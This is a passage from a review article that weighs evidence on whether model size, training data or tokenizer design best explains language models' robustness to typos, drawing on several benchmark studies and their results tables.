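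The models ranked in the same order on real mistakes. Peters and Martins translated social media posts, mostly from Twitter, both as written and after human editors had normalised the spelling. From English to German, estimated quality was lower on the original posts by 6.5 points for OPUS, 2.7 for NLLB, 1.7 for Tower and 1.2 for GPT-3.5.

These systems differ in much more than size, and Peters and Martins warn against attributing the whole effect to it. They ran the letter-swap test on two more sizes of NLLB and on M2M, an older multilingual system. NLLB with 1.3 billion parameters did about as well as the 3.3-billion version, and the 600-million version did worse, which would fit a benefit from size that levels off. But M2M, which at 1.2 billion parameters is almost the same size as the middle NLLB model, degraded nearly as much as the tiny OPUS models, and Peters and Martins leave the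 reason open.

*Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) also found that a model can be accurate on clean text and still tolerate typos poorly. It tested 41 models on identifying what a user wants from a short command. Qwen2-7B had the highest clean accuracy, at 71.8 percent, but it lost nearly nine times as many points to typos as its successor, Qwen2.5-7B. The test used 500 commands and a single random set of typos, so the exact ratio is uncertain. Still, the two models come from the same developer and are about the same size, so parameter count doesn't explain the difference.

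These comparisons support the case for size by showing that typo tolerance is a distinct ability, so the Qwen3 results reflect more than larger models being better at mathematics. But the comparisons also show that something other than size can change typo tolerance a great deal.

People sometimes also cite *Robustness of Large Language Models to Perturbations in Text* (Singh, Singh and Vatsal, 2024) for the claim that modern models no longer have BERT's weakness. The paper compares the numerical representations that models produce for clean and corrupted versions of a text. If the two are nearly identical, the corruption presumably hasn't changed how the model interprets the text. The revised abstract concludes that generative models are robust, and Singh and colleagues call this a departure from BERT.

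The paper's measurements don't support that contrast. After five rounds of corruption to a set of essays, the similarity was 91 out of 100 for both BERT and an OpenAI model, but 32 for Llama 3, by far the larger of the two models whose size is public. On film reviews, it was 95 for BERT, 94 for the OpenAI model and 70 for Llama 3. The method may be unfair to Llama 3, which wasn't designed to summarise a whole text in one representation, and feeding it longer passages improved its results. Similar representations also don't guarantee correct answers, since BERT's accuracy fell sharply in many of the earlier typo tests. The paper provides little evidence about whether size helps.

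### How far the trend reaches

The three studies that test several dense sizes within a family, by Zhuo, Zhao and Yu and their colleagues, contain 15 steps from one size to the next. The relative drop shrinks in 13 of them. If size made no difference and each step were equally likely to go either way, the drop would shrink in 13 or more steps about 0.4 percent of the time. The evidence is somewhat weaker than this figure implies, because neighbouring steps share a model and some models, such as Qwen3-8B, appear in all three studies. But both exceptions are the step from Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3-4B, so they look more like a quirk of that pair than a general failure of the trend.

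All 15 steps lie between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters. Above 32 billion, the within-family evidence comes mainly from the word puzzles given to GPT-3 and Llama 3, and from the anomalous result for Qwen3-235B-A22B. From 8 to 32 billion parameters, each doubling in size cut the relative drop on the garbled GSM8K problems by about 8 percentage points. If that trend continued, a dense Qwen3 model with 128 billion parameters would still have a relative drop of about 20 percent, but Alibaba didn't release one to test.

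## The case that the gap persists in the largest models

Larger models usually lose less accuracy to typos, but they still lose some. Researchers who emphasise this remaining loss argue that people expect too much of scale. Romanou and colleagues used Brittlebench to test leading commercial models, and concluded that their sensitivity is "qualitatively similar to that of smaller open-weight models", whose parameters anyone can download. They built Brittlebench partly to test a common assumption that the leading models, with their broader training data and greater computing power, give stable answers however a question is formatted. They consider this assumption poorly tested because most earlier studies used small open-weight models or tried only a few kinds of change.

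### Typos and the other word-level edits

Brittlebench's main results cover eight models on six multiple-choice tests, including MMLU. Romanou and colleagues altered the questions in 15 ways, which they sort into four groups:

- Word-level edits are typos, split words, merged words, deleted stop words (very common words such as "of" and "to"), spaces around punctuation, and runs of extra spaces.
- Prompt padding puts five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end of the text.
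- Prompt augmentation adds a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase.
- Paraphrasing rewords the question by changing its vocabulary, its grammar or anything else that keeps the meaning.

For each group of edits, the paper reports the worst-in-group drop, which is clean accuracy minus accuracy under the most harmful edit. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 lost 0.2 points to spaces around punctuation, 1.9 each to split and merged words, 4.3 to typos, 4.6 to deleted stop words and 6.5 to runs of spaces. Its word-level figure is therefore 6.5, although its average drop across the six edits was 3.2 and its drop from typos was 4.3.

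The relative drops in the table come from comparing the clean scores with the results for typos alone, which are in an appendix.

| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Worst word-level drop (points) | Drop from typos alone (points) | Relative drop from typos (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 6.49 | 4.28 | 5.4 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0 | 9.32 | 9.32 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.7 | 9.27 | 9.27 | 12.2 |
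| Qwen3-8B | 78.5 | 8.50 | 8.50 | 10.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5 | 7.54 | 7.54 | 9.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.5 | 9.42 | 9.32 | 21.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 64.7 | 7.08 | 7.08 | 10.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.4 | 7.49 | 7.49 | 11.3 |

Typos were the most harmful word-level edit for six of the eight models, and all eight lost at least 4 points to them. Romanou and colleagues randomly resampled the six tests 10,000 times and recalculated the word-level drops each time. The 95 percent interval lies well above zero for every model. But the intervals are wide. GPT-5's runs from 4.1 to 17.2 points, so its loss depends heavily on which tests go into the average.

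The paper's abstract reports that average performance fell by as much as about 21 percent. That figure is unrelated to typos and matches the drop in Llama-3.1-8B's score, from 43.5 to 21.9 percent, when quotation marks surrounded its prompts. By comparison, according to the introduction, typos lowered Opus 4.5's performance on MMLU by roughly 2 percent.

### How the set-up affects the size of the loss

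Brittlebench's typos are much denser than those in ordinary writing. Its default settings give each word a 50 percent chance of a typo, and each character a 50 percent chance. If losses shrank in proportion to the typo rate, Opus 4.5 would lose about 0.4 points and GPT-5 about 0.9 at the 5 percent error rate that Náplava and colleagues measured in native-speaking students' writing. This is a rough extrapolation. Romanou and colleagues found that the accuracy of two large open models fell fairly steadily, but not in a straight line, as the number of typos in the questions increased.

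With so many altered letters, some questions may be hard for anyone to read. The check that found crucial information intact in 99.8 percent of cases doesn't fully rule this out, because the judges compared each altered question with the original. A garbled word is easier to recognise next to the correct one. Even a perfect reader who saw only the altered question might therefore lose a little accuracy.

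The commercial models' scores also depend on how the researchers ran them. They ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and it answered fewer clean questions correctly than Qwen3-4B, a model small enough to run on a laptop. They regard GPT-5's results as a lower bound on how well it can handle altered questions. The 12.6 percent relative drop is therefore little evidence of how GPT-5 would perform at its best.

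Opus 4.5 lost less accuracy in a separate analysis by Romanou and colleagues, which pooled all the questions and left out those where their program couldn't extract an answer. Without step-by-step reasoning, the model scored 92.0 percent on clean text. Typos, deleted stop words and extra spaces lowered this by an average of 2.8 points, compared with 5.1 in the main results. Some of the difference may come from answers in the wrong format, and some from the pooling, which gives most of the weight to MMLU because it has by far the most questions.

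Other results fit the view that greater size doesn't protect a model from typos. The table above covers prompts without worked examples. When the prompts included a few, typos lowered Qwen3-32B's score by 18.3 points, about twice the drop for Qwen3-8B (8.8) or Qwen3-4B (9.0). This is the clearest reversal of the size trend in Brittlebench, but it looks like an anomaly. The worked examples lowered Qwen3-32B's score on clean prompts by almost 4 points, and four of the other five word-level edits then raised its score slightly. Something besides typos was probably interfering with its answers.

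The researchers also ran three more small models on MMLU and two of the other tests. The worst word-level edit lowered scores by 2.8 points for an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model, 5.5 for Gemma 3 4B and 6.0 for Phi-4-mini, compared with 6.2 for Opus 4.5 and 12.2 for GPT-5. On these three tests, Llama-3.1-70B lost slightly more than Llama-3.1-8B. However, these are absolute drops on multiple-choice tests, which make weak models look more robust than they are.

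Word-level edits did the most damage on HumanEval, a test of writing short computer programs. Qwen3-32B's score fell from 37.2 to 0.9 percent, and Llama-3.3-70B's from 47.6 to 1.8 percent. The models copied the errors into their code, writing "numbe r" where the program needed "number", so the code no longer ran. Romanou and colleagues note that the intended logic was often intact. A model can therefore understand a misspelled request and still fail because it reproduces the misspelling.

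### Separating hard questions from unstable answers

Average accuracy can hide instability. If a typo turns one right answer wrong and another wrong answer right, the average stays the same. To measure this, Romanou and colleagues let Y be 1 when a model answers a version of a question correctly and 0 when it doesn't. They then split the variance of Y into two parts:

Var(Y) = Var_D(E_P[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(Y | D)]

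Here D is the question and P is the change made to it. E_P[Y | D] is the share of a question's versions that the model gets right, and Var_D(E_P[Y | D]), the item difficulty, measures how much that share varies between questions. E_D[Var_P(Y | D)], the prompt sensitivity, measures how much the results vary between versions of the same question, averaged over all questions. The model's brittleness score is the prompt sensitivity divided by the total variance.

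Suppose a model taking a ten-question test always gets six questions right, always gets two wrong, and gets the other two right in half of their versions. Its overall accuracy is 70 percent, so the total variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The last two questions each have a variance of 0.25 and the other eight have none, so prompt sensitivity, the average across all ten, is 0.05. Item difficulty accounts for the other 0.16, and the brittleness score is 0.05 / 0.21, or about 24 percent.

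In Brittlebench, the score is roughly 50 percent for most of the open models, large and small, and over 25 percent for the commercial ones. Romanou and colleagues take this as evidence that the problem persists at every scale.

But similar scores don't mean similar losses, because the score can rise as a model improves. Suppose a weak model always gets 40 percent of questions right, always gets 40 percent wrong, and gets the other 20 percent right half the time. Its brittleness score is 20 percent. A strong model that always gets 90 percent right and gets the other 10 percent right half the time has a score of 53 percent, even though its answers vary on half as many questions. It has so few consistent failures that this variation makes up most of the remaining variance. The researchers give a similar explanation for the high scores on MMLU and GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. They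 suggest that many models now do about equally well on these tests, so sensitivity to the prompt is the main thing that separates them.

The score also combines all 15 changes, including the padding that badly hurt open models, so it can't show how much instability typos cause. Each model answered each version only once, so the score includes any random variation between runs. Romanou and colleagues therefore treat their estimate of prompt sensitivity as an upper bound.

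### Whether typos change the rankings

A single change altered the ranking of the six open models in 63 percent of cases, counting each change on each test as one case. Typos were about average in this respect. Romanou and colleagues compared the clean and altered rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match exactly. The average for typos was 0.82 without worked examples and 0.95 with them. With six models, swapping one pair of neighbours in the ranking gives 0.94 and swapping three separate pairs gives 0.83, so typos without worked examples reshuffled the models about as much as three such swaps.

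These changes happened on individual tests and largely cancelled out. When scores are averaged over all six tests, the six open models rank in the same order with and without typos. The order does change when commercial models are included. Qwen3-32B leads Opus 4.5 by 2.9 points on clean text, but Opus 4.5 leads by 0.4 on text with typos. Someone choosing between the two for messy text could therefore pick the wrong one by looking only at clean scores.

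### GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o

Zhu and colleagues found large losses with much lighter noise. They changed one letter in 10 percent of the words, by either keyboard noise or a letter swap, on BoolQ, GSM8K and the everyday reasoning tests PIQA and HellaSwag. GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in 2026, had its reasoning mode off (its losses were larger with the mode on). The table gives averages over the four tests and the relative drops calculated from them.

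| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Keyboard noise: drop in points (relative) | Letter swaps: drop in points (relative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90.8 | 9.3 (10%) | 5.0 (6%) |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 8.0 (9%) | 6.0 (7%) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9 | 13.7 (16%) | 16.7 (19%) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.4 | 12.4 (15%) | 17.2 (21%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6 | 14.6 (21%) | 15.7 (23%) |
| Mistral-7B | 58.8 | 11.2 (19%) | 12.9 (22%) |

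This is probably the best evidence that ordinary-looking typos still matter in a leading model. GPT-5.4 lost about a tenth of its accuracy when every tenth word had one wrong letter. It also did no better than GPT-4o, a model two years older, although the comparison is rough. The commercial models answered only 100 questions per test, so a score near 85 percent has a standard error of about 2 points, and the 1.3-point difference between the two models' losses from keyboard typos could easily be due to chance. The open models answered 1,000 questions per test, three times over.

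In the same table, the commercial models also have smaller relative drops than the small models, roughly half as large under keyboard noise and about a third as large under letter swaps. The most useful comparison is between Qwen3.5-9B and GPT-4o, because their clean scores are within a point of each other. Qwen3.5-9B lost almost three times as many points to letter swaps. OpenAI hasn't published the size of either of its models, so the advantage can't be confidently attributed to parameter count.

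Zhu and colleagues also tested one larger model of known size, Llama-3.3-70B, on 100 questions each from BoolQ and GSM8K. Keyboard noise lowered its score by about 1 point on each test, while Llama-3.1-8B lost 11 points on BoolQ and 18 on GSM8K. Letter swaps didn't affect the 70B model's BoolQ score but lowered its GSM8K score by 13 points, compared with 28 for the 8B model. On a different sample of GSM8K questions, the 70B model lost 5 points with keyboard noise and 16 with swaps, which suggests how much results from these small tests can vary.

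The researchers also tested harder mathematics and Chinese. On algebra problems from a competition-level test, the 70-billion-parameter model lost 6 points with keyboard noise and 8 with swaps. It also lost 4 points with harmless fillers such as "um", so much of the loss from typos may be chance. On Chinese school mathematics, it lost 30 points with what they call keyboard noise, but this noise replaced characters with their neighbours in Unicode, the standard numbering of the world's characters. People don't type Chinese by choosing from that list, so the result is weak evidence about real typing errors.

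### Small models, and typos in Korean

*LANTERN* found no clear link between size and robustness, but it tested no models above 14 billion parameters. In the paper, Kodavali and Singh of Samsung list this as a limitation and leave open whether larger models would do better. The study is therefore weak evidence about the largest models, although people may read it as applying to them.

Its MMLU scores, however, weakly suggest that larger models tolerate typos better. The table compares smaller and larger models from the same developer when half the words in each question had typos.

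| Smaller model | Relative drop (%) | Larger model | Relative drop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, instruction-tuned | 12.0 | Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 10.5 |
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8 billion) | 15.4 | Phi-4 (14 billion) | 8.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B, base | 10.1 | Gemma-7B, base | 5.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B, instruction-tuned | 8.1 | Gemma-7B, instruction-tuned | 13.1 |

The larger model holds up better in three of the four pairs. In the other pair, the 7-billion-parameter model is from an older generation than the 2-billion-parameter one and scored lower even on clean text.

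*LANTERN* also describes the small Gemma models as the most robust on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, because they scored above their clean baselines. The base model's score rose from 7.4 percent on clean questions to 22.2 percent when a tenth of the words had typos. The clean run was probably faulty, because typos can't plausibly triple a model's accuracy and 7.4 percent is worse than guessing on a test with up to ten options per question. Without a reliable baseline, there's little reason to think these models were unusually robust on MMLU-Pro.

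The losses in *LANTERN* are much smaller than those that Zhu and colleagues report. With typos in 10 percent of words, the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B lost 1.8 points on MMLU in *LANTERN* and an average of 14.6 points to keyboard noise in Zhu and colleagues' study. In this case, losses varied far more between studies than between small and large models. The tests differ, and Kodavali and Singh left the answer options clean. *perturber* (2026), which describes a shared software library of 68 text changes, attributes part of the problem to researchers writing their own code for each study, since small differences in that code make the results hard to compare.

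*Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) supports the view that the gap persists with evidence from another writing system, Korean, in which letters called jamo combine into syllable blocks. Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and a later version of Qwen3-235B-A22B both lost more accuracy on exam questions to errors in the letters than to missing spaces. The paper suggests that the weakness is therefore "not a limitation of model scale". That goes further than the result, which compares two kinds of error in large models and doesn't show whether letter errors hurt them less than they hurt small models.

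### Smaller or gone

Brittlebench's own figures offer some support for the view that tolerance grows with size. The relative drop from typos is 12.2 percent for Qwen3-4B and 9.2 percent for Qwen3-32B. In Llama 3.1, it halves between 8 and 70 billion parameters. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* reports a similar decline in small decision-making models, up to 9 billion parameters. Typos changed 13.6 percent of choices at 3 billion and 6.0 percent at 9 billion, though these models come from different families.

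The two camps partly disagree about whether success means that the performance loss from noise shrinks as models grow or that it disappears. Zhao and colleagues accept that the loss shrinks and that it has not disappeared. The absolute drops give some support to the stronger claim that large models are about as fragile as small ones, but the relative drops give much less.

The slow pace of improvement is a better argument for the sceptics. With very heavy typos in Brittlebench, Qwen3's relative drop in performance shrank by about 1 percentage point with each doubling in model size. Halving the remaining drop would take about five more doublings if it kept shrinking by a point each time, or about seven if it kept shrinking by the same proportion. That would mean a dense model with somewhere between 1 and 4 trillion parameters. Three models from one family are weak evidence for such a forecast,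 and better training could halve the drop sooner.

GPT-5.4 is the newest flagship model with published results on typos. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released stronger models since, and nobody appears to have run a comparable test on them.

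## The case that training data matters more than parameter count

Two models with the same number of parameters can differ more in typo tolerance than a small and a large model from one family. Researchers who emphasise training data attribute this to how much text the models were trained on, in which languages, and with how many misspellings. The tokenizer is part of this explanation because it determines which tokens a model receives for a misspelled word, both in training and in use.

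### Nine models and typos from Wikipedia

Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues proposed the data explanation after comparing nine multilingual models. They collected thousands of real misspellings in each of six languages by searching Wikipedia edit histories for words that editors had changed by a single letter. They put these into 9 to 15 percent of the words in XNLI and in SNIPS, a test where a model identifies what a user wants from a short command. For a third test, finding the names of people, places and organisations, they simulated keyboard noise because Wikipedia's corrections include few misspelled names.

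| Model | Parameters | Average loss on all three tests (points) | Loss on English XNLI (points) | Relative drop on finding names (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 179 million | 3.58 | 10.6 | 4.3 |
| XLM-R | 279 million | 3.29 | 9.6 | 3.9 |
| mT5 | 300 million | 2.47 | 8.1 | 5.3 |
| mT5 | 580 million | 2.95 | 10.2 | 4.5 |
| mT5 | 1.2 billion | 2.76 | 8.4 | 3.9 |
| mT5 | 3.7 billion | 2.64 | 7.0 | 5.3 |
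| BLOOM | 7 billion | 4.27 | 7.1 | 14.3 |
| Falcon | 7 billion | 3.67 | 6.1 | 9.3 |
| mT5 | 13 billion | 2.27 | 5.3 | 4.3 |

On average, the decoders Falcon and BLOOM lost more performance under noise than every mT5 model, and more than mBERT and XLM-R, two encoders with less than a twentieth of their parameters. Among the mT5 models, average loss doesn't consistently rise or fall with size either. According to the paper's text, the 300-million model is the most vulnerable of them, but in its table that model has the second-smallest average loss, behind only the 13-billion one. The small model had less accuracy to lose, since it scored 69 percent on clean XNLI, compared with 79 percent for the next size up.

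Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues argue that mT5 did best mainly because it was trained on the most text, and they list 2,733 billion tokens of English for mT5, 750 billion for Falcon and 112 billion for BLOOM. But the mT5 figure seems to be the size of the collection Google drew from, not the amount used in training. English made up 5.67 percent of mT5's training text, so 2,733 billion English tokens would imply a total of 48 trillion tokens, while the same calculation for Spanish gives 14 trillion. Google trained mT5 on about 1 trillion tokens, of which about 57 billion were English. By that count, mT5 was trained on about half as much English as BLOOM and less than a tenth as much as Falcon, which contradicts their explanation.

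The models' designs differ too. Falcon and BLOOM did badly mainly at finding names, and Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues suggest that learning to predict the next word prepares a model less well for this task than learning to fill in blanks. mT5's losses also look smaller because its scores were low to begin with. On clean text, the mT5 models scored between 38 and 53 out of 100 at finding names, while mBERT and XLM-R scored about 90. As a share of those scores, mT5 lost about as much as mBERT and XLM-R.

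The study tested all nine models on English XNLI with real typos, and on that test the larger models mostly had smaller performance losses. Falcon and BLOOM lost about as much as their parameter counts would predict. The study therefore gives much weaker support than its averages suggest to the hypothesis that training data matters more than parameter count.

### Same size, different training

Comparisons between models of about the same size are better evidence that training data matters. In *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, typos lowered Qwen2-7B's score by 11.7 points but Qwen2.5-7B's by only 1.3. Alibaba trained the newer model on about 18 trillion tokens, compared with 7 trillion for Qwen2-7B. Llama-3.1-8B lost 6.9 points. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained further to write out its reasoning lost 25.9, although the test's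 limit of 20 tokens per answer may have hurt its performance.

On misspelled commands, Qwen2.5-7B scored about 61 percent and Qwen2-7B about 60. Qwen2.5-7B lost less accuracy to typos, but it started lower, at 62.4 percent on clean commands compared with 71.8 for Qwen2-7B. Alibaba also changed the instruction tuning between versions, which could have altered either score.

In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled experiment. They trained 14 models of about 1 billion parameters, each with a different existing tokenizer but the same architecture, mix of languages and number of training tokens. They also trained the version with Llama's tokenizer at two other sizes. They tested the models on easy multiple-choice questions in five languages, which native speakers had altered in many ways. The "noise" category of alterations covers typos, keyboard errors, missing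 letters, missing spaces and errors from scanning software.

The table compares some of these models with ones that Meta, Google and Alibaba trained on far more text using the same tokenizers.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Training text (trillions of tokens) | Relative drop from noise, English (%) | Relative drop from noise, other languages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokSuite, Llama tokenizer | 0.3 | 0.1 | 20 | 26 |
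| TokSuite, Llama tokenizer | 1 | 0.1 | 15 | 24 |
| TokSuite, Llama tokenizer | 7 | 0.1 | 9 | 14 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 | up to 9 | 8 | 18 |
| TokSuite, Gemma tokenizer | 1 | 0.1 | 16 | 25 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| TokSuite, Qwen tokenizer | 1 | 0.1 | 16 | 23 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7 | 36 | 6 | 18 |

With each tokenizer, the model trained on more text lost much less performance in English. This is probably the best evidence that training data matters when model size is roughly fixed. But the models differ in more than their training data. Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-1.7B are somewhat larger than their TokSuite counterparts, and Meta and Google trained their small models partly to imitate bigger ones.

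The same table has some of the best evidence that size matters. The three TokSuite models with Llama's tokenizer had identical training, yet the drop roughly halves between 0.3 and 7 billion parameters. In English, the gap between the 1- and 7-billion-parameter models can't be due to greater skill at the questions, since both answered every clean question correctly. It can't be due to exposure to more misspellings either, because all three models were trained on the same text. The English part of that text was FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational web pages that probably contains fewer typos than the web as a whole.

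The English figures are uncertain, however. The same 1-billion-parameter model lost 9 percent, not 15, in another of the paper's comparisons, and two copies trained from different random starting values lost 9 and 14 percent. The advantage of size is clearer in the other languages, where all three 1-billion-parameter versions lost between 24 and 29 percent, compared with 14 percent for the 7-billion-parameter model.

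Altıntaş and colleagues conclude that tokenizer design affects robustness more than parameter count or training duration. They base this on averages over many kinds of change, including missing accents and decorative Unicode lettering, most of which did about equal harm at every model size. The paper makes an exception for noise, the category that includes typos. In English, the drops from noise range from 10 to 19 percent across all 14 tokenizers, a spread no wider than the gap between the smallest and largest Llama-style models.

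### What the tokenizer contributes

Models trained on the same number of tokens can be trained on very different amounts of text. One TokSuite model treats each byte as a token, so its 100 billion tokens came to about 100 gigabytes. Gemma's tokenizer fits more letters into each token, and the model that used it trained on 471 gigabytes. Noise still reduced the byte-level model's performance less, by 14 percent in English and 18 percent in other languages, compared with 16 and 25 percent for the model with Gemma's tokenizer.

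To check whether unequal amounts of training text had distorted their results, Altıntaş and colleagues retrained four of the models on identical text. Noise then lowered English performance by 12 to 15 percent, instead of 11 to 16. One of the four was trained on 70 percent more tokens than before, but its tolerance didn't improve. At this scale, a moderate amount of extra training did little to improve tolerance, though these models were trained on far less text than commercial ones.

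The model whose performance dropped least with English noise used TokenMonster, an English-only tokenizer with just 32,000 entries. The researchers credit its consistency. For example, TokenMonster uses the same entry for "hello" with or without a space in front, while many tokenizers have separate entries. A misspelling such as "teh" may also get its own token if it is common enough in the text a tokenizer is trained on, so the typo no longer splits the word into pieces.

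Models that work directly with bytes show how much the form of the input can matter when model size is fixed. *Byte Latent Transformer* (2024) describes a model that groups bytes into variable-length patches instead of using a fixed vocabulary. On a noisy version of HellaSwag, it averaged 8 points more than a token-based model trained on the same data, and it also beat Llama 3.1, which was trained on 16 times as much data. *Hierarchical Autoregressive Transformers* (2025) also reports smaller drops in performance for a model that builds words from bytes when 10 percent of the characters in each word were scrambled, randomised or deleted.

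The advantage doesn't hold across all languages. When Altıntaş and colleagues tested a 1-billion-parameter version of the Byte Latent Transformer on their questions, noise lowered its performance by only 6 percent in English but by 23 percent in other languages, no better than most of their own models.

A tokenizer can also limit how much a model learns from typos. *MANTa* (2022) compared T5 with two byte-based models on test text in which 5 to 15 percent of the bytes had been changed. Before fine-tuning on similarly noisy text, all three handled the noise about equally well. After that fine-tuning, the byte-based models adapted at every noise level, while T5's performance fell quickly as the noise increased.

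*Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models* (2026) found a similar ceiling in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Its score on text with spaces between the letters of each word stayed at 46.6 even after ten passes through noisy training examples. The score of a byte-level model derived from it rose from 48.8 to 56.1. Spaced-out letters are an extreme case, but the result suggests that more training on noisy text won't always help if the tokenizer hides the spelling.

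### Familiar typos and familiar languages

If models learn to handle typos from their training data, they should handle the mistakes people make better than random ones. Zhao and colleagues tested this on Gemma 3 4B in English, German, French and Hindi, comparing their keyboard-based typo generator, MulTypo, with one that makes random edits. On MGSM math problems, the model scored 53.8 percent with realistic typos in 10 percent of words and 46.9 percent with random ones. At a typo rate of 70 percent, the scores were 38.8 and 12.0 percent. Across five tests and three typo rates, the model scored higher with realistic typos in 13 of 15 cases.

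A second comparison, with Qwen3-4B, gave more mixed results. Random typos did significantly more damage in reading comprehension and mathematics at every typo rate, but in translation only at the highest rate. On XNLI and the multilingual version of MMLU, the difference was never significant.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the models had already seen similar human typos in their training text. *Models In a Spelling Bee* (2021) offers some independent support for a link between frequency and spelling knowledge. It found that RoBERTa-large stores more about the spelling of tokens that appeared often in its training text. But MulTypo's errors may also be easier for reasons unrelated to familiarity, since it never changes the first letter of a word or alters numbers. If the random generator did alter numbers, it would have made some mathematics problems unsolvable, which would fit the especially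 wide gap on MGSM.

Real typos test familiarity more directly, but they don't clearly support the argument. Zhao and colleagues also used misspellings that Aliakbarzadeh's group had collected from Wikipedia, and these hurt Gemma more than random edits did in 7 of the 15 cases. One possible reason is that some of the collected edits replaced a word with a different one, changing the meaning.

If the argument is right, models should also tolerate typos better in languages that they were trained on heavily. Zhao and colleagues report the following relative drops in score at a typo rate of 10 percent. A negative number means the score rose slightly.

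| Language | Gemma 3 (%) | Qwen3 (%) | OLMo 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −2.0 | 5.6 | 3.0 |
| French | 2.8 | 3.3 | 6.3 |
| German | 1.5 | 4.0 | 6.4 |
| Greek | −0.2 | 6.5 | 5.1 |
| Russian | 11.9 | 4.7 | 15.8 |
| Arabic | 9.7 | 5.5 | 6.9 |
| Hindi | 9.4 | 10.0 | 8.6 |
| Bengali | 10.6 | 17.5 | 5.9 |

Hindi did worse than English, French and German in every family, and Bengali did very badly in Gemma and Qwen. But the paper's statement that English is consistently the most robust doesn't hold for Qwen, which lost less in French, German, Russian and Arabic than in English. Russian doesn't fit the exposure argument, because there is plenty of Russian text online, yet Gemma and OLMo lost more in it than in any other language. Greek doesn't fit either, because its losses were small even though much less text is available.

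Some of this comes from the choice of tests. The Greek average leaves out mathematics, where typos do a lot of harm, and the Bengali average leaves out XNLI, where they do little. OLMo's drop in Bengali is probably modest because its clean score is only 20. The fairest comparison is between English, French, German, Arabic and Hindi, which share five kinds of test, and the expected pattern mostly holds among them. But Hindi and Arabic differ from the other three in script as well as in the amount of training text, and a tokenizer may split words in those scripts into more pieces.

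Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues found nearly the reverse, with most of their models losing more in English than in any other language. On XNLI, mBERT lost 10.6 points in English and only 3.0 in Hindi, although its training data included far more English. They attribute this partly to which words received typos, since the English test had almost twice as many misspelled verbs as the tests in the other languages they checked. The English version also had more typos overall, in 14 percent of words compared with 9 percent in Hindi. With typos this different, we can't tell from either study how much of the gap between two languages comes from training data.

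### Training on misspelled text

Adding typos to a model's training examples tests the exposure argument more directly. When Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues fine-tuned BLOOM on noisy examples of the name-finding task, the gap between its clean and noisy scores shrank from 6.1 to 3.4 points in English and from 9.6 to 4.9 in Spanish. However, part of this narrowing came from lower scores on clean text. In English, the clean score fell by 2.2 points and the noisy score rose by only 0.5. In Spanish, the clean score fell by 2.0 points and the noisy score rose by 2.7.

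CharBERT, the small encoder pre-trained to restore misspelled words, remains stronger evidence, but there seems to be no equivalent experiment on a modern decoder. *Enhancing Linguistic Competence of Language Models through Pre-training with Language Learning Tasks* (2026) includes typo correction, with roughly 3 to 8 percent of characters replaced, but mixes it with other training tasks. *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data* (2026) corrupts training text, for example by shuffling tokens, and measures how well the model then predicts text, not how well it handles a user's typos.

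It's also unclear how many typos are in the web text that models are trained on, because nobody appears to have published a count. *PromptSet* (2024), a collection of prompts that programmers wrote into their software, gives a rough idea of how common typos are in one kind of writing. A spelling checker flagged about 17,000 likely errors, and a manual check of 200 suggested that 33 to 40 percent were real, which works out to a typo in about one prompt in eight. Web pages could contain many more or many fewer, and developers' quality filters probably remove some of the worst.

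### How to separate data from parameters

Developers usually train larger models on more text, so comparing finished models can't fully separate the effect of parameter count from that of training data. A cleaner experiment would train models of several sizes on several amounts of the same text, with one tokenizer, and test them all on the same typos. TokSuite does this for three sizes but only one amount of text, so it doesn't show how typo tolerance at each size changes with more training data.

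Researchers could separate the effect of the amount of training data from that of parameter count without training new models, by testing saved checkpoints, which are copies of a model from different points in its training. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, has released them for its Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and all read the same text in the same order. No published study seems to have measured typo tolerance across these checkpoints. The closest work is *Broken Tokens?* (2025), which compares models before and after instruction tuning, but it splits correctly spelled words into unusual tokens instead of misspelling them.

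Pythia models answer questions poorly, so accuracy would be a crude measure of their progress. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) uses a better measure to compare optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model's parameters during training. It tests how well models predict a fixed set of web pages with four kinds of typo at five levels of severity. If data matters more than size, a small Pythia model should keep getting better at predicting such pages as it trains on more text, and should come close to the larger models. If parameters matter more, the larger models should do better from early in training and keep their lead, after allowing for how well each model predicts the clean versions.

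Checkpoints still wouldn't show whether a model benefits from training on misspellings or just from training on more text. To find out, someone would have to train two copies of one model on the same pages, with the spelling corrected for one copy. If exposure to misspellings matters, the copy trained on corrected text should do worse on typos, even though both have the same number of parameters.

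## How the choice of measure changes the answer

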